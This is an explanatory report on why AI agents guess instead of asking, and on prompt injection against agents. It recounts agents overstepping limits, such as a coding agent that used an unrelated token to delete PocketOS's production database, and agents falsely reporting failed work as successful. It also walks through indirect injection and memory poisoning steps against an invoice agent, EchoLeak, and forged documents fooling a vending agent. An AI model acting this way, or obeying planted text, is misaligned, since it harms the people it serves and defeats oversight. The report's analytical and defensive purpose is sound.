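Suppose asking a clerk about an invoice costs $20, including the clerk's time and the delay, and the answer would prevent a $200,000 error. The agent should ask whenever the chance of error is above 1 in 10,000, because the expected loss from going ahead is then more than $20. An agent that is 99 per cent confident has a 1 per cent chance of error even if its confidence is accurate. Its expected loss from going ahead is $2,000, a hundred times the cost of asking.

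| Possible error | Cost of the error | Confidence needed to go ahead without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Filing an invoice in the wrong folder | $40 | 50% |
| Missing a discount for early payment | $2,000 | 99% |
| Paying an account from which the bank cannot recover the money | $200,000 | 99.99% |

The same level of confidence can therefore be enough for one action and far too low for another. High thresholds are also hard to use, because it is difficult to check whether an agent that reports 99.99 per cent confidence is right that often. A company would need about 30,000 test decisions without a mistake to show with 95 per cent certainty that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000. For the most expensive errors, a fixed rule such as "always ask before paying a new account" is more practical than relying on the agent's estimate.

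The calculation assumes that the person who answers will catch the error. If they would catch only one error in ten, the threshold rises to 1 in 1,000, because most questions would not prevent the error. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 per cent of permission requests. Many of those approvals are surely correct, but people who approve nearly everything may stop reading closely. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that as software agents asked more questions, their performance often levelled off or fell, while the burden on users grew.

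### How well agents predict their own success

The rule requires an estimate of the chance of error, and agents have estimated this poorly. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems that typically require changes to several files. A second agent built on the same model then estimated the chance of success.

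The second agent made this estimate at different points. Before the work began, it saw only the task and the existing code. Partway through, it saw the steps taken so far. At the end, it saw the finished patch (the set of proposed changes) and judged whether the patch was correct. In another version of the final review, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| Model | Actual success rate | Estimate before starting | Estimate after seeing the patch | Estimate after looking for bugs |
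|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

All these averages are far too high. The estimates were also weak at separating good patches from bad ones. A common measure of this is how often a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 50 per cent. In the ordinary final review, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 58 per cent, Claude 55 and Gemini 51.

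All three models scored slightly higher on the estimates they made before the work began, when they had less information. The differences were not statistically significant, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the agent gave a browser task a 45 per cent chance of success beforehand and correctly identified the main risk as not knowing the exact name of a setting. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82 per cent, but the patch failed.

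Estimates made partway through a task were no more useful. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58 per cent a quarter of the way through to 17 per cent at three quarters, below its true success rate. Its confidence fell by similar amounts on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed, so a company that stopped work whenever confidence dropped would have abandoned many runs that would have succeeded.

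Telling agents to look for bugs brought their estimates closer to reality, but it lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates for good and bad patches almost equally. A simple statistical correction to the ordinary estimates gave better calibration without the more expensive review, though such a correction cannot make the estimates better at separating good patches from bad ones.

Asking several models for a second opinion did not solve the problem either. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87 per cent of tasks, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right.

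The tasks were hard, which left a lot of room for overconfidence, so the gap between predicted and actual success would probably be smaller on routine work. The reviewing agents could read files but not run tests, which coding agents can usually do in normal use. The discrimination scores are imprecise because there were only 22 to 35 successes per model, but the evidence for a large gap is much stronger.

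### How often agents notice that a request is incomplete

An estimate of success doesn't show why an agent is unsure. The task may be difficult, or the user may have left something out, and only in the second case should the agent ask the user a question. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, asked agents to rate the two separately. The agent first rated how incomplete the request was, from 0 to 1, and had to ask for clarification if the rating reached 0.5. It then chose an action and rated its confidence in it.

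Matsnev tested five models on 100 tasks each in an online shop and in the household simulation ALFWorld. In half of the tasks, he removed details such as the colour of a product or the object to move. If the agent asked about a missing detail, it received the full request and carried on. A comparison version collected only a single confidence score, although its instructions also told the agent to seek clarification when key details were missing.

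With the single score, the models asked for clarification on only 6 to 30 per cent of the incomplete shopping requests. With two ratings, the range was 11 to 83 per cent. GPT-5.1 barely improved, from 9 to 11 per cent, and nearly three quarters of its questions were about requests with nothing removed. It did much better in the household tasks, where it asked for clarification on 48 per cent of incomplete requests and rarely asked unnecessary questions. An instruction to "put something in a container" is visibly incomplete, whereas a request for a shirt under a certain price looks complete unless the agent suspects that the buyer also wants a certain colour.

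The extra ratings may hurt performance. Average success across all the benchmarks fell from 28.6 to 27.0 per cent, though the difference is small and each agent attempted each task only once. Matsnev also found runs in which the agent spent much of its reasoning debating whether the request was complete.

A coding agent that guesses wrong can do more damage than a shopping agent that buys the wrong shirt. Ji and colleagues tested coding agents on jobs such as deleting old branches of code, rolling back a release and removing stored files. They started with 69 kinds of task based on real incidents or documented tool behaviour, and wrote each instruction in 32 versions. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target and whether they said the target was on a contained system or a shared one. A vague instruction might refer to "the old one"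 when several items matched. The environment and the correct action stayed the same across versions.

The team tested five combinations of model and harness, with confirmation prompts switched off. In 56 to 68 per cent of the runs where an agent acted, it affected something it should not have or used a broader action than the task required. Most actions on wrong targets came from instructions that did not identify the target clearly. Signs that a mistake would affect a shared system barely reduced the agents' willingness to act, though an agent should ask at a lower level of doubt when a mistake would do more harm.

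Most of the 32 versions are deliberately vague, so these rates do not apply to ordinary instructions. Switching off confirmations also removed a protection that many users keep. The comparison between contained and shared systems is more informative because nothing else about the task changed.

### Agents that see the problem and go ahead

Computer-use agents operate a desktop with a mouse and keyboard. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 90 desktop tasks for blind goal-directedness, its term for a tendency to pursue a goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. One third of the tasks involved files with harmful content, one third were ambiguous, and one third were contradictory or impossible.

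Another model judged the records. On average, the agents showed this tendency in 80.8 per cent of tasks and fully carried out the undesired action in 41.3 per cent. For the ambiguous tasks alone, the figures were 74.0 and 42.6 per cent. In one ambiguous task, the user asked the agent to run a script that tidied a folder. The folder contained two scripts, and agents often chose one by its name and ran it without reading it, deleting all the files.

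Some agents noticed the problem but went ahead anyway. When o4-mini was asked to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them, it wrote that this was insecure, recommended a safer setting and then typed the insecure command. Claude Sonnet 4 recognised that a 20,000 GB partition would not fit on a 54 GB disk but tried to create it because the user had asked. These agents failed in choosing what to do after they had noticed the problem, so better detection of missing or contradictory information would not have helped.

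When Shayegani and colleagues told agents to pause and reflect before each step, Claude Opus 4's rate fell from 63.3 to 21.1 per cent and GPT-4.1's from 84.4 to 44.4 per cent. Other models improved less. The researchers designed and refined the tasks to provoke this behaviour, so the rates are weak evidence of how often it happens in everyday use. The agents could declare a task failed but had no dedicated way to ask the user a question. All nine models are from 2025 or earlier.

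### Why agents guess

One proposed cause is how developers score models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) points out that most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with even a 1 per cent chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Models trained and selected for high scores will tend to guess, as students do in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

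Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At a threshold of 90 per cent, the model loses nine points for a mistake, so guessing improves its expected score only if it is more than 90 per cent likely to be right. To match the stakes of the $200,000 payment, the threshold would have to be 99.99 per cent and the penalty 9,999 points.

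Their argument is about question answering, but many agent benchmarks create the same incentive, because an agent that stops to ask scores no better than one that fails. Matsnev cites work by Suri and colleagues, who trained a small model with a reward that took the model's certainty into account. Its accuracy in deciding when to ask for clarification rose from 36.5 to 65.2 per cent. This shows that a different reward can change the behaviour, but not how much of the original problem came from scoring.

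Matsnev suggests another cause, which is that agents judge their work after committing to an action and then tend to justify it rather than criticise it. In his comparison version, the agent wrote down its confidence only after the action, while in the new version it assessed the request first. The versions also differed in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the order.

Kaddour and colleagues' results suggest that agents find finished, plausible work persuasive whoever produced it, not just their own. The agents that reviewed the patches had not written them, although they used the same model. In a test with 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex was 23 percentage points more confident about patches from its own model than about Gemini's, but Gemini was 19 points more confident about GPT's patches than about its own. Both were overconfident in every combination.

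### False reports of success

An agent that misjudges its own work may tell the user that a failed task succeeded. A script can do this too, if a developer writes a line that prints "Backup complete" without checking the copy, but an engineer can read the script and see what the message depends on. An agent's final report is text that the model generates from its context, and nothing guarantees that it matches what happened. The clean-up agent reported the correct disk usage but wrongly described the audit records as unused exports.

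A success code from a tool does not mean that the agent made the right decision. A payment API also confirms payments to the wrong supplier, and the agent can then truthfully report that the payment went through.

Kaddour and colleagues' data suggest how often a review by the same model would miss such failures. For 72 per cent of the patches that did not work, the ordinary final review still put the chance of success at 70 per cent or higher. When the reviewer looked for bugs, that share fell to 45 per cent. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a failed one-line change to a library catalogue an 85 per cent chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer gave it 25 per cent, after following the new field through the program and finding that the output would still omit it. The bug-finding review cost about 52 cents per task, compared with 23 cents for the ordinary one.

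False reports also make retries less effective. Retries raised Agent B's success rate from 90 to 99 per cent only because someone noticed every failure. If B reported 72 per cent of its failures as successes and nobody checked, only the other 28 per cent would lead to a retry, and the overall success rate would be about 92.5 per cent.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database), a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which held its customers' live reservations and records. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was on Railway, a cloud provider.

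#### The founder's account

Jer Crane, the founder, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* a little over 30 hours later, before anyone knew whether the data could be saved. He wrote that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system used for testing, when it found a credential mismatch. It decided on its own to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway.

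To do this, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that gives a program access. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says that nothing warned the company that the token could also delete volumes. With a single API call, the agent deleted the volume, which held production data. Railway's API did not require confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

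Crane says that Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so they disappeared too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails. He blamed Cursor for failing to enforce its own safety rules and Railway for an API that could destroy production data without a further check.

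#### Railway's account

Railway gave its version in Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab agrees that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. He says the request was properly authenticated and the API treated it like any request from a script.

Crane says every Railway token effectively has full access, but Abdelwahab says users could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment. He says this token had access to the whole account. He concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice clear, and that the easiest way to create one gave more access than the work required.

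The accounts also differ on the backups. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the user's backups look unavailable in the interface. Railway recovered the database. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane's confirmation of 27 April and says the data was apparently restored in full. The publication had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

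Before the incident, someone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to the API as well.

#### What the agent did not know

If Crane's account is right, the agent deleted the volume without confirming that it belonged only to staging. It could have checked or asked, and asking would have taken a few minutes. Because a mistake could destroy every customer's live data, even a 99.9 per cent chance that the volume was safe to delete would not have justified the deletion.

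A conventional script with the wrong credential would normally have received an authentication error. It might have stopped or carried on badly, but it would not have searched other files for a token unless its developer had programmed it to. Once the agent made the call, however, the failure was conventional, because any script with the same token and volume identifier could have caused the same loss in nine seconds.

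### Why the "confession" is weak evidence

Crane then asked the agent to explain the deletion. It replied that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, that it had not read Railway's documentation, and that it had broken the rules it was given. "I guessed instead of verifying," it wrote. Crane presented the reply as an on-the-record admission.

The reply is new text that the model generated after the event. By then its context would have included the accusing question and the news that production data was gone, and probably also the rules and the earlier commands. The model could write a convincing confession from that material, whatever caused the original action. A different model that had taken no part in the event could probably write a similar first-person confession from the same log.

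Parts of the confession are easy to check. If the log contains no request for Railway's documentation, the agent did not read it during that run. The claim that it believed the deletion would affect only staging is much harder, because it concerns the reason for an earlier choice. Reasoning the model wrote before the call would be better evidence than the confession, although it may also leave out what influenced the model. Investigators could also restore the context from just before the deletion and run the model many times, with and without the safety rules or the information about staging, to see which changes affect the action.

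The Verge warned readers to be cautious in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*, since some of the details came from the chatbot itself. A chatbot's account of its own behavior may still have some value. Kaddour and colleagues cite research by Lindsey, who found that language models have a limited awareness of their internal states. But that limited awareness does not make a single explanation, written in answer to an angry customer, reliable. Nobody has published the full log, so the public evidence for the deletion and the recovery is much stronger than the evidence for any account of the agent's reasons.

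### Evidence that agents are learning to ask

One objection is that many of these results come from older models, or from tests that removed the usual opportunities to ask questions. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration has improved, particularly in Claude models, although even those remained overconfident on airline tasks. Deployed agents also ask questions regularly.

The best evidence on this comes from an Anthropic study, which The Greek Courier reproduces in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The study's clarification data cover about 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, according to MarketNews. On the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4 per cent of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1 per cent, the software company Cosmic reports. Both rates rose as goals became more complex, but Claude's rose faster. Among Anthropic staff, average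 human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

These figures show that a widely used agent asks for clarification, and asks more often when the work is harder. We can't tell how often it guessed when it should have asked, because nobody knows how many of the remaining turns had something important missing. Fewer interventions may mean that users had less to correct or were watching less closely, though the higher success rate favours the first explanation. The clarification data also come from sessions with a person present. The Decoder reports that on Anthropic's public API, 87 per cent of tool calls for simple tasks had some form of human oversight, but only 67 per cent of those for complex tasks did.

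Tests whose instructions have known gaps can measure how often an agent fails to ask when it should. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to decide when clarification is worthwhile. It asked for clarification on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions, and it decided correctly whether to ask in about 84 per cent of all cases. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tests current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 100 software projects whose initial requirements are incomplete. It separately scores how well an agent clarifies the requirements and whether the finished software passes its tests, so a lucky guess does not count as good judgement.

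*CLEAT*'s agent still missed about one vague instruction in seven. That may be acceptable when the missing detail is a shirt's colour, since the buyer can return the shirt. When a payment error could lose $200,000, a check that rejects any invoice without a currency would be safer, because it does not depend on the agent noticing the omission.

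## Manipulation through the data an agent processes

Suppliers write part of the text that an invoice-processing agent reads before it acts. That text can mislead the agent by accident, as when an invoice leaves out its currency, or on purpose, if the supplier is dishonest. Conventional programs that act for more than one person were vulnerable to a version of this deliberate manipulation decades before language models existed.

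### The compiler that overwrote the bills

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) described the weakness through what Hardy called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare's engineers had given it permission to write there, but the same directory held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission for that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

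The code that wrote the debugging output was correct at first, but Hardy argues that it became wrong when the engineers gave the compiler its extra permission. The compiler then had authority from both the customer and Tymshare, with no way to specify which it was using for a given file. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A customer without access to the billing file would have had no capability for it, and so could not have named it as the destination.

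### SQL injection and its cure

Tymshare's customer could choose only the target of something the compiler already did. SQL injection lets an outsider add new operations.

Programs send commands to most databases in a language called SQL. Many programs build a command by joining their own text to something a user typed. To look up a supplier, for example, a program might put the supplier's name between single quotation marks. The name O'Brien then causes an error, because the apostrophe closes the quotation early and the database reads "Brien" as part of the command. An attacker can do the same thing deliberately by typing an apostrophe followed by a command of their own.

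Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program first sends the command with an empty slot for the name, and the database works out what the command does. The program then sends the name separately, and the database treats it only as a value, whatever characters it contains. An engineer can confirm by reading the code that nothing typed into the field will ever run as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes in its December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites.

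### Why a language model has no such slot

Prompt injection is an attack in which text that a developer meant as data acts as an instruction to a language model. David C gives the example of a system that scores job applications. The recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV go into the same prompt, and a candidate can hide a sentence in the CV that asks for a favourable decision.

David C considers it dangerous to treat this attack like SQL injection, as many security professionals do, because the comparison suggests that a similar cure exists. A database handles commands and values by different processes, so engineers can keep them apart. A model has only one process, which predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, so the instruction and the CV both affect the prediction.

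Developers do try to help models distinguish instructions from data. A harness can label the CV as untrusted, and model developers train their models to prioritise the user's instructions over anything in a document. But the label is more text in the same context, and training only changes how likely the model is to respect it. A database, by contrast, never runs a value in a parameterised query as a command. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

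### From an outsider's text to a completed action

At first, people discussing prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider places instructions in material that the model will read while working for someone else. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools, and on test applications they had built.

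An attack on the invoice agent could go as follows:

1. An outsider emails the company an invoice. Besides the usual details, it contains a passage addressed to any AI system that reads it, perhaps in white letters on a white background.
2. An employee asks the agent to process the day's invoices. The harness opens the file and adds its full text to the context.
3. The model chooses its next action from a context that now contains both the employee's request and the outsider's passage. On some runs, it requests a tool call that serves the outsider, such as a change to another supplier's bank details.
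4. The harness carries out the call with the agent's credentials. The API accepts it, because the agent has permission to edit supplier records.
5. The agent finishes the invoices and reports that it has done so. The next payment to that supplier goes to the outsider.

The outsider never logs in to the company's systems, and the employee asks for nothing unusual. The outsider also doesn't need to know how those systems work. Someone who attacks a database has to write a command that the database can parse, but Greshake and colleagues observed that if the planted text gives a model only a goal, the model may be able to work out the steps.

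According to Greshake and colleagues, the text can also arrive in web pages that a search returns, emails, imported code, images, and passages a user copies from a website and pastes into a chat. A short passage can direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere, which makes the first one easier to overlook.

### When an injection does harm

An injection can do serious damage only if the agent reads text that outsiders can influence, has access to something valuable, and can act or send information out. An agent that reads strangers' emails but has no tools cannot move money, though it can still give its user a false summary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes injection as especially dangerous when an agent has both access to private data and the power to act, because the attacker can then steal information or trigger unauthorised actions.

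All three conditions were present in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office documents and email, when the security company Aim Security found a flaw it called EchoLeak in 2025. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents, then write internal information into the web address of an image. The employee's software would request the image automatically, sending the information to the outsider without anyone clicking anything. Copilot could load images only from approved sites, but the researchers got around this by sending the request through an approved Microsoft address. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that it had affected no customers.

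There is better evidence that attackers are now attempting these attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports on a study by Ox Security, a security vendor, of 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, including agent skills and MCP servers, which connect agents to tools through a common standard. Of the MCP servers that Ox flagged, 22 per cent contained prompt injection or a poisoned tool description, while 16 per cent ran code when someone installed or loaded them. Of the flagged skills, 26 per cent contained prompt injection or a poisoned tool description, none ran code when installed or loaded, and 44 per cent contained instructions to send data out. These percentages cover only flagged components, so they show which methods attackers use, not how risky an average tool is. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*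 (Underhill, 2026) also reports that criminals are developing tools for such attacks.

### Persuasion and false facts

An outsider can change an agent's behaviour without giving it any instruction. For example, a fraudster posing as a supplier might email the company to say that the supplier has changed banks and give a new account number, a trick also used on human clerks. An agent asked to pay the supplier needs an account number, and the email provides one. A filter for hidden commands would miss the email because it contains none. Genuine suppliers send the same message when they change banks, so even a perfect reader could not tell the two apart from the text. The company has to confirm the change outside the email, such as by calling the phone number it already has on file.

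Persuasion helped ruin a vending business that Claude ran in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. According to the newspaper's account from late 2025, journalists talked the agent into giving goods away and also used forged documents. One was meant to prove that the business was a public-benefit company whose purposes included fun for the newspaper's staff. Another was a fake record of a board decision to suspend the authority of a second AI agent, which was there to keep the first in check. The vending agent accepted the documents and went back to giving everything away.

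Haggling is a normal part of a shop's business, so the agent had to consider what customers wrote, whereas it could have ignored a command hidden in an invoice. Payment software set to reject any price below cost would have done so no matter what customers argued.

Tool sellers can also try to persuade agents. Faghih and colleagues changed how often models selected a tool by editing its description, and some of the edits merely made claims, such as that the tool was actively maintained. A company selling a tool could use such claims to win business from a better competitor. The tool's description would contain no malicious code or commands, and might even be true.

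Planted claims can also affect what an agent tells its user. Greshake and colleagues found that a chatbot might search for more evidence for a planted claim, misreport search results, or show sources selectively. The user then sees a confident summary with references.

The prompt injection success rates that AI companies publish measure how often agents follow planted instructions. An agent could resist every planted instruction and still pay the wrong account because it relied on false information in an email.

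### How memory makes an influence last

An injection normally loses its effect when the run ends and the harness discards the context. But if the agent saves notes for later tasks, the planted text can remain in them after the run. Greshake and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that an attack could persist if a model copied the injection into its memory, and could spread if several applications shared that memory.

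Security researchers call this memory poisoning. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia explains that an agent may act on a planted fact or instruction weeks later, in a conversation that has nothing to do with the attacker. For the invoice agent, the note might read "this supplier's new account ends in 4417". The agent may have written the note itself while summarising a fraudulent email. If the note omits its source, nothing in a later run marks it as less trustworthy than a fact from the company's own records. Someone who examines only that later run will not find the attack, because the fraudulent email is no longer in the context.

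Removal is also harder, because restarting the agent does not help and someone who deletes the note must also find any other notes, records or summaries that the agent based on it. Kasabji says that mainly researchers have demonstrated the technique so far, and that attackers do not yet use it widely. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that separate research teams published four attacks on agents within ten days in July, one of which was memory poisoning.

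### How often attacks succeed

An attack success rate means little unless you know how many attempts the attacker had, which safeguards were on, and whether the attacker could adapt the text to the model being tested. The table gives recent results from Anthropic, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and university research described in Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026).

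Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran public competitions in which people attacked agents. Its benchmark reuses a selection of those attacks. Anthropic's coding and computer-use tests use Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which improves its attacks by trial and error. "Probes" are classifiers that inspect each tool result for injected instructions before the model acts on it. Auto mode combines the probes with a second classifier, which blocks dangerous tool calls. The Opus 5 results are for the version that reasons before it acts.

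| Model and test | Attempts per scenario | Safeguards outside the model | Did attacks adapt to the model? | At least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, 1,130 Gray Swan attacks | 15 | None | No | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 1,810 Gray Swan attacks | 15 | On | No | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 200 | None | Only to earlier models | 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 200 | Probes | Only to earlier models | 4 of 40 |
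| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 200 | None, then probes | Yes | 1 of 14 both times |
| Claude Opus 5, web browser | 10 | None | Yes, according to Anthropic | 11 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5, web browser | 10 | Auto mode | Yes, according to Anthropic | 0 of 129 |
| Small open models trained to resist injection | About 250 | None | Yes | Up to 10% of 40 |

Opus 5 and Astra faced different attacks, so the difference between the first two rows does not mean that Opus 5 is four times as secure as Astra. Against the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, Anthropic's selection of attacks had a success rate of 20.0 per cent and OpenAI's had a rate of 27.0 per cent.

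A different test can reverse a ranking. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, attacks succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time against Sol, 3.32 per cent against the smaller Terra and 2.94 per cent against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. But Luna did worst on the Gray Swan attacks that Anthropic used, with a success rate for attackers of 43.9 per cent within 15 attempts, compared with 30.4 per cent for Terra and 20.0 per cent for Sol.

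The browser test recorded no successful attacks in 1,290 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.2 per cent. Anthropic does not say whether the attackers refined their attacks against auto mode itself. One result of zero also guarantees little. In February, VentureBeat reported that all attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment had failed, with 200 attempts and no safeguards. In July, attacks in Anthropic's coding test succeeded against Opus 4.8, a later model, in 23 of 40 scenarios, so either the later model was weaker or the later attacks were stronger.

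### Why the number of attempts matters

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes an attack success rate of 1 per cent, which Anthropic measured for an earlier system, as a meaningful risk. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Making that many attempts by email costs almost nothing.

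Real attempts are not fully independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. If attempts were independent, the success rate would have been about 38 per cent after ten and 99 per cent after 100. The measured rates were 33.6 and 63 per cent. Some scenarios resist nearly every attack while others fail repeatedly, much as ordinary failures often cluster in particular tasks.

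The same clustering appears in Anthropic's coding test without probes. About 45 of 8,000 attempts succeeded, or 0.56 per cent. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, those 45 successes would have broken about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but they broke only 13. Assuming independence therefore overstates the danger to a typical deployment, but the success rate for a single attempt understates it, because an attacker who kept trying broke nearly a third of the scenarios.

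An attacker can also make many attempts at once. Anthropic notes that one passage on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. If 10,000 agents read the page and each has a 1 per cent chance of obeying, about 100 will obey. In other respects the tests favour the attacker, because a real outsider usually cannot see how the target responds, and repeated failures may be noticed. David C advises companies to log failed tool calls because they may be the first sign that someone is refining an attack.

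### Training and filters

The most direct defence is to train the model on attacks. OpenAI uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to search for injections that work, and trains its models to resist them while still completing the user's task. On OpenAI's own tests, which use GPT-Red's attacks, the success rate of indirect injections fell from 3.77 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21 per cent for Astra, a factor of about 18. On the Gray Swan attacks, it fell by a factor of about three. A model probably improves most against the kind of attacker it trained with.

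Training a model on more attacks does not always make it better at resisting new ones. According to Help Net Security, researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two published attack tools against the same small model, Qwen3-4B. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers retrained the model on each set and tested both versions with three new kinds of attack on 40 tasks that the model had previously failed to protect. At worst, the version trained on PISmith's attacks failed in 19 tasks and the other in 11. The test was small, but the larger set gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. The researchers attribute this to attack tools' tendency to find one trick and reword it thousands of times.

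They then built PIPETTE, which rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Off-the-shelf attacks on the retrained agent succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time on average, though attackers who could adapt still exploited up to a tenth of the 40 weak spots. The training did not make the agent overcautious, a common problem with such methods, which can teach a model to abandon the task whenever something looks suspicious. Without an attack, the retrained Qwen3-4B completed 65 per cent of its tasks, compared with 62 per cent before.

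Filters inspect an agent's input without changing the agent's model. They can be added to any agent, but they are also models that an attacker can try to fool, and they can remove information the agent needs. PromptGuard, a detection tool, discards any document it flags. Under one of the attacks in the same study, it blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE did, but the agent completed the user's task only 16 per cent of the time. An attacker who only wanted to stop a company from processing invoices might therefore succeed even if the filter blocked the injection.

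David C is sceptical of filters that search for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack without limit. He prefers techniques that mark outside material as data, which Microsoft calls spotlighting, because they can make attacks harder. Anthropic's auto mode adds a second classifier that checks outgoing actions, so an attack that gets past the first must still produce a tool call that the second accepts. The added protection depends on the two classifiers having different weaknesses.

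### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

A different approach accepts that an outsider may control what the model writes, but limits the consequences. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich described the best-known design of this kind, CaMeL, in 2025. It uses two models and a piece of conventional software.

Suppose an employee asks CaMeL to pay an invoice if it matches the purchase order. The first model receives the employee's request but not the invoice, and writes a short program: read the invoice, extract the amount and the payee, compare them with the order, pay if they match. The second model reads the invoice, but it has no tools and can only return the values the program specifies. The conventional software runs the program and records where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks the call against rules that people wrote, such as "pay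 only to an account number from the supplier register".

An instruction hidden in the invoice can't add a step to the program, because the model that writes the steps never reads the invoice. It can make the second model return a wrong account number, but the software tracks where the number came from and blocks the payment. The same rule would stop the fraudulent email about a new bank account, even though that email contains no command for a filter to find. This approach is close to Hardy's remedy. CaMeL stands for "capabilities for machine learning", and each value carries a record of how the program may use it.

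The protection makes an agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks, compared with 84 per cent for the same kind of agent without it. Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. The design works badly for some jobs, such as when an employee asks an agent to carry out whatever a customer's email requests, because the steps depend on the email and can't be programmed in advance. The design also doesn't check whether a summary is true, so the second model can still misreport a document in plain language.

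Microsoft's FIDES, a related approach, controls the flow of information to block indirect injections deterministically, according to PYMNTS. David C recommends a simpler rule from an online discussion: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent that has just opened a stranger's email could then do only what the company would let the stranger do. The rule is easy to enforce, but an agent that follows it strictly cannot read an invoice and then pay it, so another part of the system has to make the payment.

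### Whether the problem can be solved

OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, whose headline suggests the opposite. David C argues that if a model has no internal boundary between instructions and data, testing cannot prove that it will ignore the next injection, which supports OpenAI's view.

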